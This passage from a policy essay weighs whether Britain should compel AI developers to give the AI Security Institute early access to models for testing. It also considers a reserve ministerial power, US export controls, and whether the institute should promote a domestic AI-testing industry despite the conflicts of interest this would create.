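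METR avoids this problem by refusing money from the leading developers. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which shows that donors can fund serious work. But it has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and it still needs a developer's permission for access.

### Would companies cooperate less?

Reynolds objects that compulsion might lose Britain access to the best models. It seems more likely that companies would stay but do only what the law required. A statute can oblige a developer to provide a model by a certain date, but not to mention that the model behaved strangely last month. Some of AISI's most useful access, such as model versions with safeguards removed and regular talks with technical staff, came from negotiation. Company lawyers might allow less of this if every answer could be used against the company.

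There is a little evidence on Reynolds's worry. Smith, arguing against regulation, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. But the EU has a binding AI law and Britain does not, and the difference is only four percentage points. Other laws, such as those on privacy, may explain some of that gap. The figures also cover releases to customers, so they do not show how regulation would affect testers' early access.

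Some developers say they want compulsory rules, and this support makes a general withdrawal from Britain look less likely, though a company that supports a law in principle may still resist a particular clause. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that OpenAI has called for mandatory safety requirements and independent assessments of the most advanced developers. It also points out that rich companies can afford such tests more easily than small ones.

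Parliament could also give ministers a reserve power to compel access, which they could use only if a developer refused it or repeatedly delivered models late. AISI would keep its voluntary agreements, and companies would have a reason to honour them because compulsion would be worse for them. Araujo and colleagues suspect that the mere possibility of a law already helps the institutes, and an enacted power would be a more credible threat. Ministers who wanted a developer's investment might never use the power, so the law would need to let AISI report a refusal directly to Parliament.

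A British law alone could not have settled the 2026 dispute, because the White House had reportedly asked the companies to withhold their models. The US government can also impose export controls, as it did on Anthropic's models that summer, according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*. A company facing an American ban and a British demand would obey the ban. Britain needs an agreement with Washington for such cases. The business committee wants ministers to seek cooperation on access to models when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

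### An institute with an industry to support

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also suggest that AISI do more work that doesn't depend on early access. They want it to support British companies that test and verify AI systems. AISI would develop Inspect, its free testing software, into a common standard, and help decide what the government should require when it buys testing for sensitive uses. The UK Accreditation Service, a separate body, would certify the firms. The industry already adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and the government thinks this could reach nearly £20 billion by 2030. The business committee also hopes Britain will export these services.

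The plan would keep AISI useful if a developer or the White House cut it off again. It would also let more firms test how AI systems work in hospitals and benefits offices, which AISI is too small to do. Buying rules would give the government some influence without a new law, since a company that wanted public contracts would have to accept the tests.

But the plan would give AISI a commercial interest that it doesn't have now. In November, AISI warned about the limits of current safety techniques. That warning is awkward for an industry that sells confidence in AI, and a body responsible for the industry's growth might soften it. AISI would also have its own reputation to protect if a certified firm using AISI's software approved a dangerous product.

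The developers would also be among the industry's customers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri name Faculty as one of the firms that have grown up around AISI, and Anthropic is now paying Faculty to evaluate its models. AISI could therefore depend on developers indirectly, because they would provide income to the firms it was meant to help. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that the new role would go beyond AISI's remit and need a deliberate political decision, but they do not address this conflict.

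The government could leave promotion of the industry to its business department and have AISI check the industry's work. AISI could repeat a random sample of each firm's tests, as the researchers did with the auditors in Gujarat, and publish how often the results differed. Some British firms would lose contracts as a result, so an institute that ministers judged by the industry's sales would find these checks hard to carry out.
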